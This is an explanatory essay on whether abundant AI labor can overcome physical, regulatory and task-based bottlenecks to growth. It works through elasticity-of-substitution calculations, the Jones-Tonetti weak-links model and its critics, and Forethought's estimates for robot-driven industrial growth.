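# Whether abundant AI labor will remove the bottlenecks that limit it

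## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI labor is the cognitive work that copies of AI models can do, such as writing software, designing parts and planning experiments. Its quantity depends on the computing power available to run them, so a firm with enough chips could put a million AI engineers to work at once. If the firm asked them for a better battery, they might have a design in a week. The firm would still have to build a factory, connect it to the power grid and get a permit for the site, each of which can take years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that a new power plant or high-tech factory takes roughly one to three years, before any permit delays. The fastest case it gives is Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which took ten months. If design used to take two years and construction three, the million engineers would cut a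 five-year project to about three years, and adding a second million would save almost no more time.

Many economists see an example like this as showing a limit on what AI can do for growth, because even with abundant thinking, growth would still depend on how quickly factories and grids could be built and permits issued. People who expect AI to transform the economy quickly reply that the million engineers could work on those bottlenecks. The two sides disagree about whether that would work and, even more, about how long it would take.

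### Complements, bottlenecks and σ

A complement is an input that makes another input more valuable, as a factory does for an engineer. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots does little when there are no planes left for them to fly. The planes are then the bottleneck, the scarce complement that currently limits output.

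How tightly a bottleneck binds depends on how easily one input can stand in for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma): the percentage by which firms shift the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by one percent. A small calculation shows how much turns on it. Let output Y come from AI labor A and factories B in the textbook form with a constant elasticity:

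Y = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs, AI labor and factories, start at 1, so output also starts at 1. AI labor first increases 100-fold while the number of factories stays the same, and then the number of factories doubles.

| σ | Output with 100 times the AI labor | Output with 100 times the AI labor and twice the factories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 |
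| 2 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

At σ = 2, the hundredfold increase multiplies output by 30. At σ = 0.3, it adds 35 percent, and a millionfold increase would add the same 35 percent, because the AI term in the sum is already close to zero. Output has a cap like this whenever σ is below 1. The cap depends on the weights, which are arbitrary here. If factories had a weight of a tenth instead of a half, the cap would rise to about 2.7 times the original output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) build their model of the economy on this case. They use "weak links" to mean essential tasks whose low output limits total output however well the other tasks go, and their slides for a January 2026 talk equate weak links with σ < 1.

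In the last column, doubling the factories doubles output at σ = 0.3 but adds only about 8 percent at σ = 2. The low σ that makes extra AI labor nearly worthless therefore also makes extra factories extremely valuable, which gives anyone who owns a lot of AI labor a strong reason to use it to relieve the shortage. They can use it to produce more of the scarce input (a larger B) or to find ways of doing without it, which amounts to a higher σ.

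### The claim, premise by premise

The claim that abundant AI labor will remove its own bottlenecks needs four things to be true.

1. AI labor becomes abundant.
2. Its owners can direct it at what is scarce: at building robots, finding substitutes for scarce inputs, speeding up regulation and expanding the energy supply.
3. Those efforts succeed.
4. They succeed soon enough to matter.

Both sides mostly grant the first premise, at least for the sake of argument. *The Great Inflection?* (2023) is a debate between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of the research group Epoch. They begin by assuming AI that can perform most or all of the tasks people now do. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, kept up for at least a decade. Given such AI, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth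 at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

Besiroglu argues for the second premise from prices. If AI makes knowledge work cheap and leaves manufacturing expensive, investors will try to remove whatever keeps manufacturing expensive. Clancy agrees that research and development follows opportunities like this, and cites economic studies that document it. But formal models can leave this effect out. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model a single stock of ideas raises productivity across all tasks, so nobody can aim research at the bottleneck task. He thinks the incentive to do so would be intense, but admits that extending the model to allow targeted research is far easier to suggest than to do.

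The main disagreement is over the third and fourth premises. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", such as crops that take a season to grow, jobs that leave no data for a machine to learn from, licences, planning rules and materials. He worries that together they will make the pace slower than the optimists predict, though he does not think any one of them would stop explosive growth and he expects people to overcome many of them. The historical record also supports his view. Throughout the twentieth century there was an incentive to automate whatever work remained, and spending on research rose, yet US growth stayed at about 2 percent a year.

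Besiroglu answers that earlier machines automated small parts of production one at a time, and each required expensive changes around it, whereas an AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once. The supply of such AI also grows with investment in a way that the supply of engineers never did. Clancy's history seems to show that incentives alone are not enough, but it cannot settle what happens when research effort rises a thousandfold, because that has never happened. Besiroglu's answer depends heavily on AI being able to do everything a person can do, including manual work.

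### How the optimists expect it to go

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the version of the claim that economists quote. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) open *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* with his prediction of automated AI engineers "solving all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything". He gives his reasoning in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He starts with AI research because researchers do it entirely on computers, so it faces fewer obstacles in the physical world. He then estimates how many automated researchers the chips of 2027 could support. Tens of millions of chips, at about a dollar an hour each and about 33,000 tokens (word fragments) per dollar, would produce around a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through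 6,000 an hour, so the chips could match the output of close to 200 million people, or 100 million if half the chips run experiments. He says the inputs are rough, but the calculation is still useful because it shows that the number of automated workers is proportional to the number of chips.

The automated researchers then improve AI until it can do any cognitive work, and after that they solve robotics. Aschenbrenner thinks robotics is mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms, with the hardware well on its way, so automated researchers would be good at solving it. In factories, AI first takes over management while people still do the physical work, and robots later take over that work too.

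Aschenbrenner accepts the economists' model of complementary tasks, but argues that AI research is a small part of the economy and could accelerate while people still got haircuts in the ordinary way. This defence applies only to the first stage of his argument, not to the second, in which AI labor has to do work outside the computer. The chapter gives the second stage far less space.

Amodei is more cautious. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days, and equally the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that limit it:

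- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and hardware runs at their own pace;
- missing data;
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict;
- constraints from humans, such as laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

Many of these limits are hard in the short run and softer later. Better laboratory methods might replace some animal experiments, and a bigger particle accelerator would supply data that physicists now lack. In his view, other factors hold intelligence back heavily at first, and over time it "routes around" them, though they "never fully dissolve". In the calculation above, this means σ is low this year and higher in ten years.

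His best evidence comes from biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Cases like this suggest that insight was often what was missing, and he thinks more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. That inference is reasonable for discoveries but applies less well to building a factory or an electrical substation, where the design is often the quick part.

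MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, quantify the argument. They start from an estimate that a roughly thousandfold increase in research effort would bring more than a century of technological progress in a decade. They then adjust for physical inputs such as laboratories, pilot plants and manual work. Labor makes up about 70 percent of research and development spending, so they weight cognitive work at 0.7 and physical inputs at 0.3. If physical inputs do not grow, a tenfold speed-up requires a further 3.7-fold increase in cognitive work. To be safe, they use a factor of ten instead, which raises the total requirement to ten-thousandfold. They compare this with a projected increase of at least ten billion-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

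Much of the apparently enormous margin comes from the formula. The paper combines the two kinds of input in a Cobb-Douglas function, which sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If σ is 0.3 instead and the weights and other parameters stay the same, unlimited thinking speeds research up by a little under half. The paper concedes something close to this in a footnote. If researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel and have to wait for one experiment after another, even ten million times as many researchers would give a speed-up only somewhat above tenfold, and the case "no longer seems clear".

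MacAskill and Moorhouse also give arguments that do not depend on the formula. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could raise the average rate of progress by themselves. When experiments are scarce, it is worth using the equivalent of millions of years of research labor to choose and design them well. The physical inputs would also grow, as people moved into running experiments under AI direction and robots later took over. This last argument is the most important, because the cap at low σ holds only while the supply of the scarce input is fixed. They extend it to what they call the industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories and the main bottleneck to rapid industrial growth, human labor, "melts away".

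Besides Clancy, the main doubters are Jones and Tonetti, who think weak links will keep growth slow for decades, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once automation has reached the vast majority of the weak links, so the optimists' case depends on automation getting that far.

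### Delays, ceilings and constraints people choose to keep

A delay is a constraint that postpones growth until time and effort overcome it. Robots are the standard example. Situational Awareness allows "a few years of delay" for solving the algorithms, testing in the physical world and ramping up production before robots can build their own factories.

A ceiling is a limit on output or its growth that no amount of AI labor can remove. For instance, physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and Amodei notes that this limits how densely computation can be packed. Besiroglu asks anyone who claims that a raw material imposes a ceiling to show that the material is vital to the economy, that a substitute would be extremely hard to find even with much better technology, and that no effort could increase its supply about tenfold. Few materials would easily meet all three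 conditions.

Other constraints last because people want them to. A country may require its doctors and lawyers to be human even after AI systems do the work better, and parents may prefer a human nanny. More engineering does not remove constraints like these, but competition might. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if any one country waived its permit rules and grew as fast as it could, it would soon hold most of the world's industry, so the others would feel great pressure to follow. Situational Awareness makes the same point about military production. The argument is plausible for goods that countries trade or use in war, but much weaker for nannies and live concerts, where no foreign rival creates that pressure.

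Real cases mix the three. A clinical trial is slow because the body takes time to respond to a drug, the paperwork takes time, and societies insist on careful testing before a drug goes on sale. AI labor could shorten the paperwork quickly and might replace some of the testing with better prediction, but it would have to persuade voters and regulators to relax the remaining testing requirements.

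### Transition length

A constraint that only delays growth could do so for two years or forty, so the length of the delay matters. The transition length is the time from when AI does nearly all cognitive work at competitive cost until physical output has doubled and can keep doubling without more human workers. Measuring from that starting point keeps the transition length separate from the question of when such AI will arrive. The requirement that output can keep doubling excludes a single burst of growth that stalls when there are no more electricians to hire.

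The definition uses physical output because gross domestic product can be misleading here. When a sector becomes much more productive but people don't want much more of what it makes, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming did. Clancy expects the same of sectors that AI transforms, which would leave the slow sectors to dominate the statistics. An economy could therefore be building factories very quickly while its measured growth looked fairly ordinary, or it could have good growth figures from cheap software while building hardly anything new.

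The length of the transition also matters to the race between the United States and China. Davidson and colleagues define AI labor as software quality multiplied by the number of chips and the quality of each chip. American export controls that keep advanced chips out of China therefore also limit how many AI workers China can run, as the policy researcher Lennart Heim has argued. If the transition is short, the country with more AI workers could use them to build factories and weapons before its rival catches up. If it is long, delays in building power plants and getting permits will keep many of those extra workers from being used while the rival builds its own chips.

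## How tasks that AI cannot do limit total output

How long the transition takes depends heavily on which tasks still need people once AI labor is abundant. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models AI as automation that takes over one task after another. In that model, bottlenecks could hold growth down, but growth could also explode if AI automated all the work of producing both goods and new ideas. Jones and Tonetti build on that paper by letting machines and workers improve over time, and they fit their model to American data going back to 1950 so that it produces dates and growth rates.

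### How the model works

The model treats production as a fixed list of tasks, every one of them essential. On a farm, someone or something has to till the soil and plant the seed. Inventions don't lengthen the list. They provide new ways of doing old tasks, so a farmer who once tilled by hand later used an ox and a plow, and now uses a tractor steered by GPS. The tasks combine into total output Y through the same kind of formula as in the earlier example of AI labor and factories:

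Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y₁ and Y₂ are the outputs of separate tasks, the αs are their weights, and Z covers everything else that affects productivity. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes ρ equal to −7/3. The scarcest tasks matter most, as with the factories in the earlier example. In the simplest version, with a few tasks and no weights, total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task.

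Either a machine or a person can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a machine does k units of a task and rents for r, while a worker does ℓ units and earns w. The firm switches to the machine once k/r is at least ℓ/w. A machine can therefore take over a task because it has improved or because wages have risen.

When a firm first switches a task from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the firm gains only later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker barely does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, a task that costs the same either way today will cost half as much by machine in twenty years. They also estimate that if firms had never given machines any tasks beyond those machines already did in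 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving at a third of the tasks, but people's slower progress on the other two thirds would have limited total output.

These estimates depend on the share of tasks that machines do, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. The resulting shares for private business average 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and test what happens if it is off. If tasks moved to machines at only half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their forecasts use that advantage as an input, so the forecast dates are much less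 certain than the general mechanism.

### What infinitely good machines would add

Suppose AI became infinitely productive at some of the tasks, and everyone carried on exactly as before with the rest. Let s be the share of GDP that now pays for the tasks AI takes over. In competitive markets, the share of GDP that a group of tasks earns equals its share of the sum in the brackets above. When the output of the AI tasks goes to infinity, their part of the sum falls to zero, which leaves 1 − s of the original sum. Output is that sum raised to the power 1/ρ, so it rises by a factor of

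(1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ = 0.3 the exponent is 3/7, so infinitely productive software would multiply output by (1/0.98)^(3/7), a gain of 0.9 percent. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti start from the two thirds of GDP that goes to workers and assume that half of it pays for things a remote worker with a computer could do. That makes s one third, and the gain is 1.5^(3/7) = 1.19, or 19 percent. (They print 1.18.) The result depends a great deal on σ:

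| σ | Gain from infinitely productive software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones uses a simpler rule, that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. Software is 2 percent of GDP, so infinite software would make the country 2 percent richer. The rule works only when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5.

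Jones now seems to assume tighter bottlenecks than he did in March. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes the article he published that summer and reports a gain of 19 percent from replacing all cognitive labor. But that calculation assumes that cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs (s = 0.5), and with that share the formula gives 35 percent for σ = 0.3 and 19 percent for σ = 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's July reply to Jones and Tonetti, also quotes an elasticity of 0.2 from their paper.

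### The evidence that σ is below 1

Most of the evidence on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, comes from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, who argue for an average elasticity of 0.3, along with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. These studies all measure substitution between capital and labor, which is not quite the same as substitution between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on the tasks machines already do and also give them some new tasks. The second response makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks are. The estimates are therefore upper bounds on σ, which is the reason for choosing a value at the low end.

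They also look at the share of income that goes to computing. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it as its price fell that its share of income would have grown. The share did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of value added in US private business, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is good evidence that computing and the rest of the economy have been complements so far. The data come from a December 2024 release, so they show little of how AI spending has affected the share.

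It is much harder to tell how far σ is below 1. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 0.5, a value that traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and notes that published estimates run from below one to above one. Charles Jones, an author of both papers, used 0.3 in March and 0.5 in September, and perhaps 0.2 between those months. His choices suggest that the evidence allows a wide range of values, across which the gain from automating all cognitive work runs from 11 to 50 percent. The estimates also describe firms reacting to fairly ordinary changes in prices and technology. None covers a period in which a third of all inputs became nearly free, and firms with twenty years to redesign their products around such a change might find substitutes that they could not find in two.

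### Three endings and two speeds

The analysis so far has assumed that AI does a fixed set of tasks. In the full model, that set grows. New ideas improve machines, the better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for research that produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel, and its outcome depends on the last few tasks.

If machines can eventually do every task, production will stop needing people. Machines can then build more machines, which also keep improving, and growth explodes. If people always have to do some tasks, automation still makes the economy far richer, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year. Nearly all income then goes to workers, because what machines make has become so plentiful that it is worth almost nothing. If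 the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, growth can either explode or settle at a steady rate, depending on how strongly new ideas lead to further ideas.

They run all three cases at two speeds. At the slower one, machines keep the advantage over people that they have had since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with constant growth. The three cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so whether machines will ever master the last few percent of tasks hardly matters over that period.

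At the faster speed, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks must always stay human. Infinite income is a mathematical result that can't be taken literally, because the model leaves out land, energy and raw materials, which could run short. The simulation also starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2 percent a year, about double the actual trend. If growth departs from its past trend later than 2020, the projected dates move later too.

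A single number, Φ, measures the strength of the flywheel. In the in-between case, growth eventually settles if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 for the slower speed and 2.06 for the faster one. Even 0.95 implies growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run, but the economy takes generations to approach that rate. With Φ at 2.06 and growth starting at 4.2 percent, a one-equation approximation reaches infinity in 22 or 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links.

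The figures above come from Version 0.4 of Jones and Tonetti's paper, dated 29 March 2026, which warns that the numbers may change, as they already have several times. Version 0.3, from January, put the advantage of machines at 5 points a year or more, while Version 0.4 puts it at 3 or more in every sector it studies. Jones's slides for a February talk showed only one simulation, based on past patterns, with an income gain of 19 percent, compared with 13 percent in Version 0.4. His slides of 1 May 2026 have newer results than Version 0.4, in which the same gain is 15 percent and growth in the fast case, which he now labels "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13 percent by 2040 instead of just under 10. The main conclusion is still that growth accelerates slowly if machines improve at their past pace, and within a few decades if they all improve like computers.

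### If people keep one task in twenty

In reply to the weak-links argument, Binder, who has estimated how fast an automated economy could grow, argues that displaced workers can move to the tasks people still do. If people keep only one task in twenty, each remaining task can get twenty times as many workers, and output can still grow 20-fold. The same model also gives a gain of 19 percent from automating all cognitive work. The two results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about where displaced workers go.

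Take an economy in which people do everything, all tasks matter equally, and each employs the same number of workers. Set the output of each task, and total output, at 1. Now AI becomes infinitely productive at 95 percent of the tasks, so that only the other 5 percent limit output. If the displaced workers stay at home, each remaining task still has an output of 1, and total output is 0.05^(−3/7), which is 20^(3/7), or about 3.6. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, the output of each goes up 20-fold, and total output is 20 × 3.6, or about 72. Other values of σ give the following multiples of the original output:

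| σ | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Binder's figure of 20 is therefore the result for σ = 0, where production needs all tasks in fixed proportions, which is the least favorable assumption for him. As long as workers can move, his figure is too low for any σ above zero.

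The gain formula holds everything except the AI tasks constant, so it leaves out workers' move to tasks that AI cannot do. The 19 percent estimate leaves it out too. Suppose cognitive workers are half the labor force and all of them switch to work that AI cannot do. Output rises 48 percent if the number of buildings and machines stays the same, and reaches about 2.4 times its original level if that number doubles to equip the new arrivals. The 19 percent is thus a fair estimate for the first year or two after a sudden change, but too low for any longer period.

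Binder's reply doesn't refute the simulations, though. Jones and Tonetti do let the simulated workers move to wherever they are most useful, and growth is still slow if past patterns continue, because machines take so long to reach 95 percent of the tasks.

The 72-fold gain also has an unrealistic starting point, an economy with no machines in it. By the estimate in Jones and Tonetti, machines already did 81 percent of tasks in 2023, and people did the other 19 percent. Going from 19 percent to 5 percent puts 3.8 times as many workers on each remaining task, where going from 100 percent to 5 put 20 times as many. The remaining gain has two parts:

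- Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. Capital earned 42 percent of income in 2023, so the gain formula with s = 0.42 gives a factor of 1.26.
- The human share of tasks falls from 19 to 5 percent and the workers move to what is left. This gives a factor of (19/5)^(10/7), or 6.7.

Multiplied together, the remaining gains raise output about 8.5-fold, or 2.2-fold if the displaced workers stay idle. The 72-fold figure also includes a gain that has already happened. In this model, the first 81 percent of automation also raised output about 8.5-fold, and 8.5 times 8.5 is about 72. Using the 20-fold or 72-fold figure as a forecast counts that earlier gain a second time.

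A factor of 8.5 allows output to double three times, which would take about eight years at 30 percent growth a year. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people improve at the tasks AI cannot do. A permanent human share of 5 percent would therefore limit output to a level well above today's, and the economy could not keep doubling without more workers.

Whether displaced workers can move to other tasks depends partly on how different the new work is. Jones gives the example of radiologists, who are more numerous and better paid today than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of the job, so when software speeds it up, radiologists can spend more time on the rest without retraining or changing employers. Moving between occupations can be harder. Korinek and colleagues give the example of a software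 engineer who may find it difficult to become an electrician.

They build that difficulty into three scenarios for the years to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32 percent higher than it would be without AI and is growing at 15 percent a year, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages outside the cognitive occupations are 34 percent higher than they would otherwise be, while cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower. Many people would retrain because of that wage gap, but it would take them years, and in the meantime output would lie between the two columns of the table.

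### Coey's case against calibrating on history

The historical calibration remains the main reason to expect slow growth, and Coey doubts that history is a good guide here. Besides objecting that the model gives nobody a way to aim research at the bottleneck, he argues that a calibration on forty or more years of evidence gives little weight to what people have learned about AI in the last three to five. Coey wrote on 11 March 2026, when the paper's headline results were 4 percent more output by 2040 and an explosion some time after 2100. Version 0.4 appeared less than three weeks later, and its computer-industry calibration partly answers his objection, since it lets the whole economy depart from its past trend. But the speed it assumes is based on decades of progress in computer manufacturing, and nobody knows whether that is the right speed for AI.

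Coey also questions the equation for new ideas. In it, progress depends on research spending and on how many ideas people have already had. The calibration sets the parameter ϕ to −2, which means that discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. AI might raise ϕ by making it easier to find and combine earlier work, and it might raise the return to spending by helping researchers choose better experiments. Fairly small changes would matter. If ϕ rose to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ would be one and a half times as large, rising from 0.95 to about 1.4 on past patterns. The economy would then eventually explode instead of settling down, though this could still take a long time because growth in that simulation picks up slowly.

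The model also has only one kind of idea, so AI that improves AI cannot advance faster than technology in general. Davidson and colleagues model the feedback loop of AI improving AI separately. Korinek and colleagues include some automation of research and find that it raises labor productivity by well under one percent by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks. But they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and say their estimate is probably a lower bound.

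Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a third input, alongside machines and people, whose number grows with investment in AI. Machines in the model are already perfect substitutes for people at any task they can do, so adding digital workers would change little unless they multiplied faster than other machines or could do more kinds of tasks. It would not directly help with tasks that need a body, such as rewiring an old building.

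Coey also proposes letting machines make people better at the tasks that stay human. In the current model, a better computer raises output only on the tasks that computers do, and when software does part of a job, Jones and Tonetti split that job into smaller tasks, some automated and some not. People's productivity on the remaining tasks grows by half a percent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. Yet AI help would be most valuable on these tasks, because once machines supply everything else without limit, total output is proportional to what people produce on them. If AI instructions let an electrician finish twice as many buildings in a week, and did the same for everyone else in the remaining jobs, output would double. This seems the most serious of Coey's objections, because it doesn't depend on a new kind of machine or a change in who does what.

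### Whether elder care limits industrial growth

Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades: helping an elderly dementia patient who is confused at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal, and playing professional sports. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. People may keep doing some of them, such as dementia care and sports, but he argues that those are not needed for "expanding Elon Musk's empire".

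The objection is a good one, and it applies to the model's assumption that all tasks combine into a single product, which households consume, firms turn into machines and laboratories spend on research. Under this assumption, a shortage of carers holds back the production of robots as much as it holds back care. In reality, care and robots are complements for consumers, who want both, but a robot factory uses no elder care.

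Suppose industry makes up a fifth of the economy and grows 30 percent a year for ten years, while the output of care, teaching and all other services stays the same. Industrial output rises almost 14-fold. If consumers combine industrial goods and services with σ = 0.3, their overall consumption, measured by the same kind of formula, rises by only 10 percent. The 10 percent figure is the better guide to how much people's lives have improved, while the 14-fold increase is more useful for estimating how many power plants or weapons the country can build.

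Growth like that requires someone who wants the output. Consumers who already have plenty of goods but too little care would not buy fourteen times as many goods. Factory owners would have to keep using their output to build more factories, or a government would have to buy it. Both are plausible in a race between countries, but less so in an economy that mostly serves households.

Elder care could still slow industry indirectly, through wages. As people got richer they would spend more on carers and teachers, and factories that still needed human workers would have to outbid them. This effect disappears once industry no longer needs those workers. The other examples are harder to set aside, because someone has to wire every new factory and substation and negotiate for the land. A fairer test of the weak-links argument would leave out nursing and sports and count only the tasks needed to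 build and run factories, mines and power plants. Jones and Tonetti's estimates don't separate those tasks from the rest.

Bayesian Investor attributes almost all of his disagreement with Jones about growth to when they expect robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects this around the end of the decade, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest simulation. He also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. This is too strong, because a low elasticity makes any scarce input a bottleneck, and an economy with robot electricians could still run short of transformers or electricity. But factories can make more transformers, whereas they can add to the supply of electricians only if robots can do the job.

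## Replacing manual workers with robots

Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages in which manual work could pass from people to machines. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would replace those workers, and eventually much smaller machines would replace the robots. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

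### From AI managers to robot factories

In the first stage, manual workers carry phones or other sensors, and AI watches their work and advises them as they go. It also reorganises factories and coordinates large projects. None of this needs new robots, so it could start soon after AI becomes good at cognitive work. Forethought estimates that physical output would rise about tenfold, from three sources:

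- Workers become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive, which is roughly the gap between top firms and the average.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave cognitive jobs.

Better workers in better firms would be six times as productive as people are now. At the growth rate of half a percent a year that Jones and Tonetti assume, a sixfold gain would take about 360 years.

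The sixfold estimate is probably too high. It relies on differences between existing workers and firms, and top firms often have better machines and products as well as better managers. Good workers also tend to join good firms, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. And ten times the output would need far more steel, electricity and machine time. Still, AI direction would only have to double physical output to reach the first milestone of the transition, and it could do that without any new robots. Output couldn't keep doubling this way, because there is a limit to how well a person can work.

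In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories begin to reproduce themselves. Many kinds of machines make parts for one another, and together they can make everything in the factory, including more robots. Using two methods, Forethought estimates that with today's hardware and plenty of AI labor, the number of robots would at first double in about a year.

One way to estimate how long factories would take to produce as much capital as they use is to divide the value of that capital by the value they add each year. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (printed as billions in the note), which gives about two years. Forethought expects AI control of factories to cut that time by a factor of two to four.

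The other method is to estimate how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought then raises the estimate to between one and two years, because a fast-growing robot industry has to build new factories and pay extra to build them quickly. Finally, it halves that estimate, assuming that AI labor replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

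The main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but the appendix concludes "a few years". The difference matters because growth accelerates from that starting rate. Robots get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, and Forethought expects between one and five doublings before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold, or nine doublings, in just over five years if the first doubling took one year, and in nearly sixteen years if it took three years.

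The third stage is speculative. Forethought imagines tiny machines that build almost anything and copy themselves every few days or weeks, since small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies, for example, can double their numbers in days. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing. Forethought offers no design for such a machine, but robots would have replaced manual workers before anyone needed one.

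The estimates for the second stage assume that AI can already control a robot as well as people control their bodies. Achieving that control and manufacturing enough robots are separate problems, and both have to be solved. A perfect control program with only 16,000 robots to run it would be of little use, as would ten million robots that drop things.

### What robots did reliably in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, or 152 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. The total grew by 9 percent that year, a rate that would double it in eight years. Most of these machines follow a script or a human operator. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch, reviewed the evidence on whether robots could pass a harder test, perceiving their surroundings and acting on their own, in 14 tasks. In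 February 2026, two of the tasks, warehouse picking and underwater inspection, were in full commercial use. Two more, food delivery and carrying passengers around a building, were in pilot use. The other ten, including wiring a computer, assembling furniture and cleaning a kitchen, were still in the laboratory.

Robots can pick items in warehouses because the owner can arrange the building around them. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks up books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99 percent of the time. But Vulcan works in an area without people and can barely move from its spot.

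Humanoid robots entered factories one workstation at a time. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoids from the Chinese company Leju that load and unload parts at a bearing factory. They succeed more than 98 percent of the time. At about 60 parts per hour of running time, that could still mean a failure every hour. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

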